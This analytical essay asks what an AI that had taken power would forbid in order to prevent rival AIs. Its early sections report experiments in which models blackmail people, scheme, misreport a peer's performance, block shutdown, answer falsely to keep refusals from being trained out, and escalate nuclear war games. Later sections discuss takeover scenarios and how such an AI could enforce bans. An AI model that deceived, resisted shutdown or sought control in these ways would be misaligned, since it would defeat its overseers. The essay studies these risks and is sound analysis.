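In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of Anthropic's post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Claude 4 blackmailed people because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When it acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from text in general, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in science fiction often do. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

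If this explanation is right, the 2025 results are weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models were copying a familiar plot rather than working out that their goals required survival. This matters for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence, which might not follow fictional plots.

Blackmail rates of 0% also call for some caution. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios close to the test can suppress blackmail there without making the model much safer elsewhere. They say that Anthropic trained only two production models this way, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test,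 though 7% is still far below the old rates.

A separate experiment compared replacing a model with deleting it. *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, used four settings that were more realistic than those in earlier experiments and found almost no scheming, defined as covertly taking a harmful action. In one setting, Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 3% of runs. The rate rose to 59% when the researchers added a passage from a commercial browser agent's instructions. It fell back to 3% when the model faced replacement but not the deletion of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI that feared rivals should still have minded being replaced. But removing a single software tool also cut the rate to 7%, and the researchers concluded that no robust underlying goal was driving the behaviour. The difference between replacement and deletion therefore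 may not reflect a settled preference.

### Models that protect other models

If AIs tended to side with one another, an AI in power might have less reason to fear the next one. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by a team led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, reports behaviour that looks like this. One model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained that other model, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions never mentioned protecting it. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model by misreporting its performance, interfering with the shutdown or saving a copy.

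*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. Models gave some protection even to peers that had been uncooperative. Gemini 3 Pro also blocked its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it did not.

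In remarks printed by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the behavior came from either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like solidarity among AIs. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), gives a reason to prefer the first explanation. It confirmed the effect in five models, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then tested four of the models after replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

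Critics say the set-up shaped the result. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the team never claimed to have found a genuine motive to protect peers, according to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a blog post that draws on reporting by Axios. Song told Kahn that nobody yet knows the cause. She also said that her prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned task. Some researchers blame such language for earlier blackmail results.

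These experiments count against the idea that models are hostile to other AIs by default. They do not test rivalry, because even the uncooperative peers were not trying to replace the first model or undo its work. A model might act differently toward a peer that was.

Lynch and colleagues tested something closer to a conflict over goals. They showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had done what its operator asked. The correct answer was "no", but the models were also told that developers would use every "no" to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview falsely answered "yes" in 86% of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a false "yes" would have counted against compliance, the rates fell to 17% and 3%.

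The difference suggests that these judges were acting on what a later AI would value, and some wrote explicitly about future versions of themselves. An AI that wants its successors to share its values has part of the motive that the rival-AI argument depends on. An AI can also show solidarity with like-minded AIs while opposing AIs that have other values, so the peer-preservation results do not rule out such opposition.

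There are reasons not to draw broad conclusions from these results. The transcripts concerned surveillance and the distress of AI systems, which Claude models often treat as moral issues. Most models from other companies gave the false answer in less than 15% of calls. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate to 7%. When explicitly given the option to decline, most Claude judges usually did, though Sonnet 4.6 still answered falsely in 27% of calls.

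Lynch and colleagues also say that they searched for failures and adapted their scenarios to particular models, so their failure rates cannot be used to rank developers. In another of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs with research that would have altered an AI's ability to report on itself. In 12 of those runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers report that it hid its interference only slightly more often when it voiced this suspicion, but they accept that 20 runs are too few to be conclusive.

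### Nuclear crises between language models

A ruler may start a preventive war against a rival because waiting would leave the ruler weaker. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in which both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the moves on a scale where 450 marks the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war.

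GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, with a median peak of 175, but won 75% of games with one, with a median peak of 900. Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 in both kinds of game, but its share of wins fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation made its chosen attack more severe. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

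Payne also included scenarios in which one state was overtaking the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 played the declining power in one of them. On turn 40 it announced a nuclear show of force but actually threatened a strategic nuclear attack, and it wrote that accepting its opponent's gains would set off further losses around the world. The threat could equally well reflect preventive reasoning or a final gamble, since turn 40 was the last turn the game allowed.

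No model in any game chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting position, in about 7% of moves. Humans would probably struggle to negotiate a looser cap on their growth or technology with an AI that behaved like this in power. But the models were playing national leaders in a story modelled on the Cold War, and they may have been imitating human writing about such leaders, which is full of threats and resolve.

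Another weakness is that the games with deadlines had different plots from the games without them, so the plots may have changed the models' behaviour instead. Payne acknowledges this, but replies that each model behaved in a recognisable way across different plots. That supports his reading but doesn't establish it, because GPT-5.2 played only eight games with deadlines.

### A model in charge of others

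None of these experiments put a model in charge of a weaker population and measured what it forbade. The peer-preservation work comes closest. In it, one model had some power over another model or a human employee and tended to be lenient, but the weaker party posed no danger to the model, which therefore had no security reason to be strict.

In a direct test, a model could govern a simulated society whose members sometimes try to build a competing AI. Researchers could vary the competitor's goals and the reliability of the model's monitoring, then record whether the model banned only the competing project or also computers, research and population growth. If the model followed the calculation in the previous section and placed some value on people's freedom, it would drop the wider bans as its monitoring improved.

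## Proposals for an AI whose task is to prevent another AI

Several writers have proposed an AI whose job is to stop people from building a competing AI. Most of them wanted it to protect humanity, so they had good reason to keep its prohibitions few. The prohibitions they did include are a rough guide to the minimum an AI would have to forbid to prevent rivals.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a general AI that would keep dangerous technology under control for up to two centuries. Goertzel looks forward to a Singularity, a burst of progress in which machines far cleverer than people transform the world. He thought nobody yet knew how to make one turn out well, and that a Nanny would give people time to find out.

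The Nanny would be cleverer than humans by about as much as humans are cleverer than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would control a huge force of robots and be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

The AI's makers would program its goals in advance. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its other work. Within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. Strong inhibitions would stop it from changing its goals, from raising its own intelligence quickly, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it had misread its instructions.

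The goal about threatening technology turns the security motive into an explicit instruction. Besides rival AIs, it would cover a weapon that could destroy the robots, and it might cover encryption strong enough to defeat the surveillance. But the Nanny's other goals give it reason to encourage much research. If it worked as intended, people would probably become healthier and richer, though barred from some fields of research.

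The Nanny is not allowed to raise its own intelligence quickly, which probably makes its ban stricter. It cannot stay safe by improving faster than human technology does, so it has to hold that technology back. An AI that was free to improve itself could permit more technology. Goertzel compares the Nanny's task to that of a clever person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, but unlike chimpanzees, people with two centuries of research ahead of them would build better tools every decade.

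Goertzel gives five premises for building a Nanny:

- Nobody can practicably halt technological progress.
- As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. He imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists.
- Humans will become less and less able to monitor such projects and stop them in time.
- A Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
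- A permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

The last premise is a value judgement, and it explains why the Nanny has an end date, though that date could be extended. Goertzel calls the 200-year term somewhat arbitrary. If people still had no safe plan when it ended, one option he mentions is to launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they found a plan after 20 years, he accepts that they might have to wait the other 180. His journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with his fifth premise.

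He acknowledges several risks. Nobody can specify the Nanny's goals perfectly, and it might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded about its own mistakes. Its developers might secretly program it to obey only them. Installing it would require either one group to act without everyone else's permission or governments to cooperate more closely than they do today. Someone might also notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo it, and he offers no solution to this. He agrees that the scheme is odious but says he knows of no realistic alternative that is less so.

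Goertzel is less worried that the Nanny would become a tyrant. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, made an early argument for instrumental convergence, but Goertzel replies that it applies to an AI competing with others of about the same strength. He says the Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone built one in secret or the Nanny met alien minds. His reply only partly works, because instrumental convergence does not depend on competition. And if the Nanny's restraint depends on having no rivals, its makers would want it to enforce the ban very strictly.

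### The Gatekeeper and the Zookeeper

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes the Gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. He credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre.

The AI would watch people with the least intrusive surveillance it could devise. It might start by spreading ideas praising human self-determination, so that few people wanted to build a superintelligence. If some researchers tried anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. Tegmark suggests that it could use microscopic machines to erase the researchers' progress from their computers and their own memories.

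Tegmark imagines the Gatekeeper guarding a society from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*. Robots there use freely shared designs to make whatever people ask for, everyone receives a basic income, and inventors work because they enjoy it. With a Gatekeeper, humans could stay in charge more or less indefinitely. They would have plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some people would merge with machines.

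Tegmark's table of outcomes still says that technological progress in this world is "forever stymied". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of the book for the Future of Life Institute, repeats the phrase. This seems odd, since the guardian forbids only the creation of another superintelligence. In the body of the chapter, Tegmark attributes the complaint to imagined critics, who argue that some achievements may be impossible without a superintelligence's help. If settling other star systems is one of them, people will never leave the solar system.

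Tegmark's account of the same society without a Gatekeeper suggests another reason. People in *Manna* connect their brains through a network called Vertebrane, which he notes might itself become superintelligent. Some live almost entirely in virtual worlds and might go on to upload their minds into computers. He sees no clear obstacle to their then enlarging those minds without limit. The Gatekeeper would have to block all these routes, so a ban on one kind of machine would also restrict brain implants, computer networks and parts of neuroscience.

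Even so, "forever stymied" is too strong. Tegmark says elsewhere in the chapter that life might spread through the cosmos under a Gatekeeper, and billions of people with almost human-level robots could keep making discoveries for a very long time. They would lose whatever only a superintelligence could discover or build. Nobody knows how much that is, so stagnation might come soon, or only after many centuries of growth.

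People under the Gatekeeper would govern themselves, but it would not protect them from each other. As long as they did not build another superintelligence, it would let them cause terrible suffering or even go extinct. Even if it interfered little with society as a whole, it could greatly affect one person, such as a scientist who loses years of memories. Because the sabotage might go unnoticed, people might never learn why one field of research kept failing.

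Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario is nearly the reverse. He supposes that an all-powerful AI keeps some humans as entertaining curiosities, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. The zoo would use very little of the AI's resources. The AI might keep only a minimal breeding population, and would provide food, safety and enough variety to make the humans interesting to observe. Real zoos aim to please visitors rather than pandas, so he expects people's lives there to be less fulfilling than they could be.

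He describes a second way humans could end up in the zoo. The AI's makers might have told it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It could follow that well-meant instruction and still leave people with very little, by keeping them happy with virtual reality and recreational drugs while using the rest of the Earth for something else.

Unlike the Gatekeeper, which might let humans die out, the Zookeeper would keep its humans alive, but it would decide almost everything about how they lived. It limits their numbers and living space because it has other uses for the planet or wants only a sample of humanity. Tegmark does not mention fear of a rival AI as a reason. In another of his scenarios, the Benevolent Dictator runs a luxurious world for people's benefit. It forbids them to build a rival superintelligence, but it too controls population for a different reason, sustainability.

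The harshest limits on human growth and technology in Tegmark's book come in a scenario with no permanent guardian. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows anything about science or technology. Robots controlled by an AI called Prometheus then raze the cities and teach the survivors to farm with early medieval tools, after which Prometheus destroys itself. Tegmark estimates that this would keep humanity free of superintelligence for over a thousand years. The scientific knowledge has to be destroyed because no AI remains to stop people from misusing it, whereas an AI that stayed could leave people their libraries.

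### Whether a safe guardian is easier to build

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute now called MIRI, argued that making the Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI, meaning one that serves human interests however capable it becomes. If so, the Nanny saves its makers little work, and Goertzel's fourth premise fails.

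Several of the Nanny's goals support the objection. To avoid acts that a majority would oppose if they knew about them, it has to predict accurately what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of. To abolish involuntary death, it has to decide which deaths are voluntary. It must protect its goals from change but still accept correction when it has misunderstood them. These are among the hardest parts of making any powerful AI safe, and they don't become easy just because the AI is only somewhat cleverer than its makers.

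Goertzel had heard a stronger version of this complaint, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI that improves itself. He found it wholly implausible, because keeping an AI's goals fixed while it redesigns itself is a very difficult problem that the Nanny mostly avoids. He is right about that problem, but the Nanny still faces the others. The Gatekeeper has a much simpler goal than the Nanny, but Tegmark requires it to keep that goal while improving itself into a superintelligence. Even this simpler goal requires a way to measure interference, and with a bad measure the AI might count one quiet murder as less intrusive than years of watching a laboratory.

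AI's development since 2011 also supports the view of Muehlhauser and Salamon. Goertzel expected the first general AIs to have explicit goals that engineers could write in. He conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be much harder if its designers poorly understood how it represented the world. Developers now train leading models on enormous amounts of data instead of writing goals in directly, so those models are closer to the harder case he described.

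A Nanny that went wrong would be a misaligned AI in power, with the surveillance and robots that people had already given it.

### Turchin's AI police

Alexey Turchin accepts the objection and tries to avoid it. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), he assumes that nobody can build a safe self-improving superintelligence, and concludes that the guardian should consist of narrow systems rather than a general intelligence. Each system would be good at a limited task, such as recognising faces or finding hidden links between people in a large database. Their strength would come from the amount of data they had, and humans would set their aims.

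His AI police would identify every laboratory and researcher able to build a dangerous AI and install monitoring in all such research centres. It would also look for warning signs in people's behaviour. He cites New Orleans, where software from the company Palantir used people's social networks to identify possible criminals for closer surveillance. The system would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without gaps in coverage, and it would watch for biological and nuclear dangers as well as unauthorised AI research.

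Setting up AI police worldwide would require someone to control the whole world. Turchin thinks the most likely candidate is the secret service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China. It would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, take over, set up the police, and then either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along some safe path. He says he does not recommend this plan and would much prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee on global risks, although he thinks the committee would need AI police too.

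The dangers he lists are mostly political. A country that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and he expects any lead to last no more than about a year. A successful takeover could produce a totalitarian world government, or a corrupt one whose leaders cared mainly about staying in office and making money. A very centralised system may also fail to watch the people at its centre. And if the government later wanted more advanced AI to help it foresee new dangers, it would face the control problem again.

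Turchin therefore answers the technical objection by moving the problem to the people in charge. His answer also depends on timing. He wrote that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind, which would leave a short period to act. The leading systems are now general-purpose models, so that period may already have passed.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it forbids | Who decides | When it ends | What humans keep |
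|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Any technology that threatens its work | The AI, within limits set by majority opinion | Within 200 years, unless people renew it | Health, plenty and supervised research |
| Gatekeeper | Another superintelligence | The AI, often in secret | Never | Self-government, near-human robots, and the freedom to harm themselves |
| Zookeeper | No stated list, but humans control almost nothing | The AI | No stated end | Food, safety and some variety |
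| AI police | Unauthorised AI research and other global dangers | The government that runs it | When that government finds a safe path, if it ever does | Most of ordinary life, without privacy |

### What a misaligned AI would keep

If a misaligned AI took power for its own purposes, its rule would have no built-in end date, and it would have no duty to limit its interference or hear appeals.

On the end date in Goertzel's proposal, the AI hands power to a more intelligent AI. A misaligned AI would want to prevent any successor that did not share its goals, so people could not end the restrictions by inventing a better AI, however safe it was.

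A misaligned AI with no duty to minimize interference could choose whichever restrictions were easiest to enforce. The Gatekeeper lets researchers work until they come close to building a superintelligence, so it has to judge how close they are. A misaligned AI could avoid that judgement by banning large computers or the whole field. But if policing takes as few resources as Carl Shulman argued, the broader ban would save it almost no resources, and even a slight concern for human freedom could lead it to act like a Gatekeeper.

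The inability to appeal matters most when the AI makes mistakes. If it wrongly classed some branch of medicine as a step towards a rival, nobody could get that research reopened, and people might not even know who had stopped it. The AI would tend to forbid doubtful cases, because a needless ban would do it almost no harm and a missed one might eventually lose it everything. Over several centuries, the list of forbidden subjects could grow long even if the AI had no wish to hold people back.

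A misaligned Nanny would keep its surveillance, its control over robots and factories, and its bans on rival AIs and on weapons that could seriously damage it. These all help an AI stay in power, whatever its final goal. It would no longer have a duty to end disease and poverty, so people might have to make their own progress in the fields still open to them.

Neither the Nanny nor the Gatekeeper requires a small population or a general ban on learning, even without its gentler features. A misaligned AI would need a separate reason to impose these limits, such as the resource motive. But Goertzel and Tegmark assume that their AIs could find and stop every dangerous project without interfering in most of life. If people could build a superintelligence with ordinary computers and published ideas, even a Gatekeeper would have to forbid a lot.

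## What a ban on rival AI would have to forbid

How much an AI in power would have to forbid depends on what people need to build a superintelligence. The most detailed list of the necessary prohibitions is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers. They wrote it for human governments, which would use it to delay superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely. The researchers tried to keep the restrictions narrow because governments would have to accept them, but they set the numerical limits low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous.

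### The draft agreement

The agreement works mainly by restricting compute, the amount of computation that goes into training or running an AI. Developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories, so inspectors can find them much more easily than software or ideas. The agreement counts compute in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations, and measures clusters of chips against Nvidia's H100.

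| Activity | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | This is slightly below the level of strong models in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better methods |
| Training a smaller model | Needs approval above 10²² FLOP | Models below this size have seemed harmless, and watching larger ones shows whether methods are improving |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Nobody can recall models already released, but governments can stop large modifications |
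| Keeping chips outside monitored sites | At most the equivalent of 16 H100s | These cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private people own that many |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which supervision begins, and two years to reach the banned level. Hobbyists could therefore experiment freely, and someone trying to cheat with a small cluster would have to keep it hidden for a long time.

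Countries would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Inspectors would check that the chips only ran existing models or did other approved work. One way to hinder training is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires them to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print them.

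Limits on compute are not enough by themselves, since better methods can make a model more capable without more compute. The agreement would therefore ban research that would greatly improve general-purpose training or spread a training run over many small sites. It would also ban research into better chip fabrication and more efficient chips, which would be easier to hide. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. They would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent a 1946 US law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, whoever produced it.

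If evidence pointed to a secret project, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Informants would receive asylum. If a country persisted, whether or not it had signed the treaty, the others could use sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military strikes on its data centres. The drafters think this is necessary because a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but only if it gave up or disabled its large chip clusters.

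A ban would mainly affect AI researchers, chip companies and the owners of data centres. Most people would keep their computers, existing chatbots and hospitals, and most scientists could carry on as before.

Anthony Aguirre, whom Tegmark credits with the idea of the Gatekeeper, proposes much looser limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure and more than any model had used at the time. He would also limit an AI's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s, so that it could not think too fast for people to control. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips, which could prove their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Aguirre's limits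 differ from MIRI's partly because he relies on liability and licensing to deal with weaker systems, and partly because little is known about how much computing power makes an AI dangerous.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A cap on compute is a substitute for a cap on ability, but better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute over time. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of g each year, the cap has to fall by a factor of gᵗ over t years to give the same protection.

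Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a historical figure of 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. The most recent broad assessment is *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure of 60 from a weighted average over many levels of ability. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, still uses as one of its inputs a 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, which makes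 g about 2.7.

The table shows how far a cap would have to fall at four of these rates. The last column applies the same fall to the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly fall | Fall over 10 years | Fall over 30 years | Unmonitored limit after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 110× | 1.3 million× | About a seventh of an H100 |
| 2.7× | 20,000× | 8 trillion× | 1/1,250 of an H100 |
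| 3× | 59,000× | 206 trillion× | 1/3,700 of an H100 |
| 10× | 10 billion× | 10³⁰× | Less than a billionth of the original 16 |

At the threefold rate, the unmonitored limit would drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years. After ten years it would be about 270 billion operations per second, less than a recent smartphone can do. After thirty years it would be 77 operations per second, less than ENIAC, a computer from 1945, could do. Nobody could train a useful model on so little, so the decline must level off eventually, but the limit could fall below what ordinary computers can do long before that.

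An enforcer then has three choices. It can stop the research that drives the decline, take away ordinary computers, or watch everyone who has one. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they choose to ban the research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also helped draft the agreement, thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett expects controlling AI through compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model.

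A research ban could also fail suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 7 in one step, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. If someone secretly found an equally large improvement, the enforcer might have no warning.

### What could halt the decline

The ban on large training runs might itself slow the improvement of methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A large part of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers buying more chips, which made old ideas more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability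 in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that improvements that work equally well at any scale account for only about 2.6-fold of that gain.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple model. Let A be the quality of the methods and T the training compute. Ability equals A × T while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, ability stays at T² however much the methods improve, so progress would eventually stop under a fixed cap on compute.

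If the only improvements to continue were those that work at any scale, and they kept their pace from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed would fall less than threefold in ten years and about fourteenfold in thirty. The unmonitored limit would still be about one H100 after thirty years, so an enforcer could leave ordinary computers alone for a long time. Over a century, though, the compute needed would fall several thousandfold even at this slow pace.

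A cap might not slow progress so much. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Under a cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that work in small runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists other ways around a shortage of compute, including better extrapolation from small experiments and progress that needs no experiments. Ho points out that the evidence for scale dependence comes from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, whose results the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. He also notes that models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

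A physical or mathematical minimum would also stop the decline, but nobody knows where it is. Current AI systems need far more data to learn than people do, so Scher and colleagues expect that much more efficient methods exist. A cap on compute would probably slow the decline, but an AI planning for centuries could not assume the decline would stop.

### How quickly methods and models spread

Limits on research are easier to enforce when few people know the methods, but AI developers still publish many of them. According to Barnett, both leading companies and smaller groups publish research on efficient ways to distribute a training run across many sites, which the draft agreement would ban. Companies could slow the spread of their methods by keeping them secret. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers will still catch up in the long run if the field as a whole keeps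 sharing some of its progress.

Finished models spread even more easily than methods. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model. Running a model is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms contribute about threefold. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, because training leaves copies on many chips.

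This matters more to an AI in power than to the governments MIRI had in mind. The draft agreement assumes nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, but after a takeover one would already exist. People might still have copies of the AI that defeated them, or of a model a few months less advanced. They would have a lot of hardware to run them on. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

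The AI would therefore have to stop people from running rival models as well as training them, and Barnett expects this to require tracking even small clusters. Its limits on computers could be harshest in the first months after a takeover, when it might confiscate every machine able to run a stored model. It might later return computing power in a form it could control.

### When the enforcer is a superintelligence

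Much of the draft agreement exists because the United States and China do not trust each other. An AI with no equal would not need the agreement's vetoes, inspection quotas or asylum for informants. It could also drop the rule that chips must be in a few declared sites, which exists so that human inspectors don't have to visit thousands of buildings. Carl Shulman argued that an AI could assign several guards to every person and still use very few of its resources.

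A superintelligence might not need fixed compute thresholds either. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. A superintelligence might be able to, and could then allow a huge training run for weather forecasting while stopping a tiny one that was likely to produce a rival.

But the enforcer would still have to react quickly. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in ten years, and one H100 could train it in under five hours. Weekly inspections would be too infrequent to stop that. The enforcer would have to be present at every sufficiently powerful computer from the start, most conveniently inside the chip. Aguirre's locks are an example of how this could work, although Scher and colleagues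 warn that current chips aren't secure enough and that good mechanisms would take years to develop. A superintelligence could presumably design better ones.

To rely on such locks, the AI would have to make all powerful chips itself or control the factories that do, and stop people from building their own. People might then have more computing power than today, on machines that block the training of a rival AI, but they would lose all privacy in what they did on a computer.

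If the AI controlled the hardware, it would gain little from also banning most AI theory, because a better training method is harmless without a machine to run it on. The case for a ban would be stronger if old chips remained hidden, or if methods became so efficient that crude home-made machines could run them. An AI that placed some value on human freedom would probably accept the small remaining risk, but one that didn't would have a reason to suppress the theory too, because published ideas last for centuries and the hardware controls might fail.

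The halt in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to give researchers time to learn how to make a superintelligence that reliably serves people. A misaligned AI would probably forbid that research. Fear of losing control might keep people from building a rival AI, but they would have strong reason to try once they knew how to control it.

The AI might also have to limit what it taught people. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Ho cites, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If people could ask the ruling AI unlimited questions, its answers might help them build a rival. It would therefore have a reason to ration its help, even in medicine or engineering, or to give people finished products without explanations.

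### What wider bans would gain

A wider ban helps the AI only if the forbidden activity gives people something they need to build a rival, such as chips, better methods or a place to work unobserved.

Restricting **chip-making** would give enforcers the most time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement lets production continue because the chips are so useful. It defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, which exempts older and cruder kinds. As AI methods improved, an enforcer would have to extend the restrictions towards the older chips used in cars and washing machines. An AI could avoid this problem by supplying locked chips. People would have to give up making chips independently, but could keep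 most of the benefits of using them.

**Brain science** is the hardest case. The draft agreement leaves open a ban on connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, and on AI modelled on the brain. The worry is that a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than the present one. This is reasonable, since the human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, and it would matter more once the misaligned AI controlled the chips that rivals would ordinarily need. A ban on detailed wiring maps and simulations might therefore benefit that AI considerably. But the same maps could help doctors treat dementia or paralysis. An enforcer could permit drugs and surgery and forbid simulations of whole brains, but it would have to judge the research between those extremes case by case.

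An AI would gain little from a general ban on **mathematics**. The ideas that have made training more efficient are mathematically fairly simple, and researchers could tell how well they worked only by training models. Someone might work out the next great improvement on paper but could not test it without a computer. An AI that controlled the computers could therefore leave mathematicians alone, except for a few who worked on the theory of learning and those who worked on cryptography, because encryption can hide forbidden work. The United States used its arms-export rules to limit the spread of encryption methods until 1996. A lock inside the chip would make restricting cryptography less necessary, since it could examine the work before anyone encrypted it.

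**Spaceflight** could put people out of inspectors' reach. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A settlement on Mars would be months away, so people who got there unobserved could work on a rival AI for a long time. If guards travelled with them, keeping people on Earth would add almost no security, so the AI would only need to ban unsupervised flights. It might set a stricter rule if it wanted the other planets' resources for itself.

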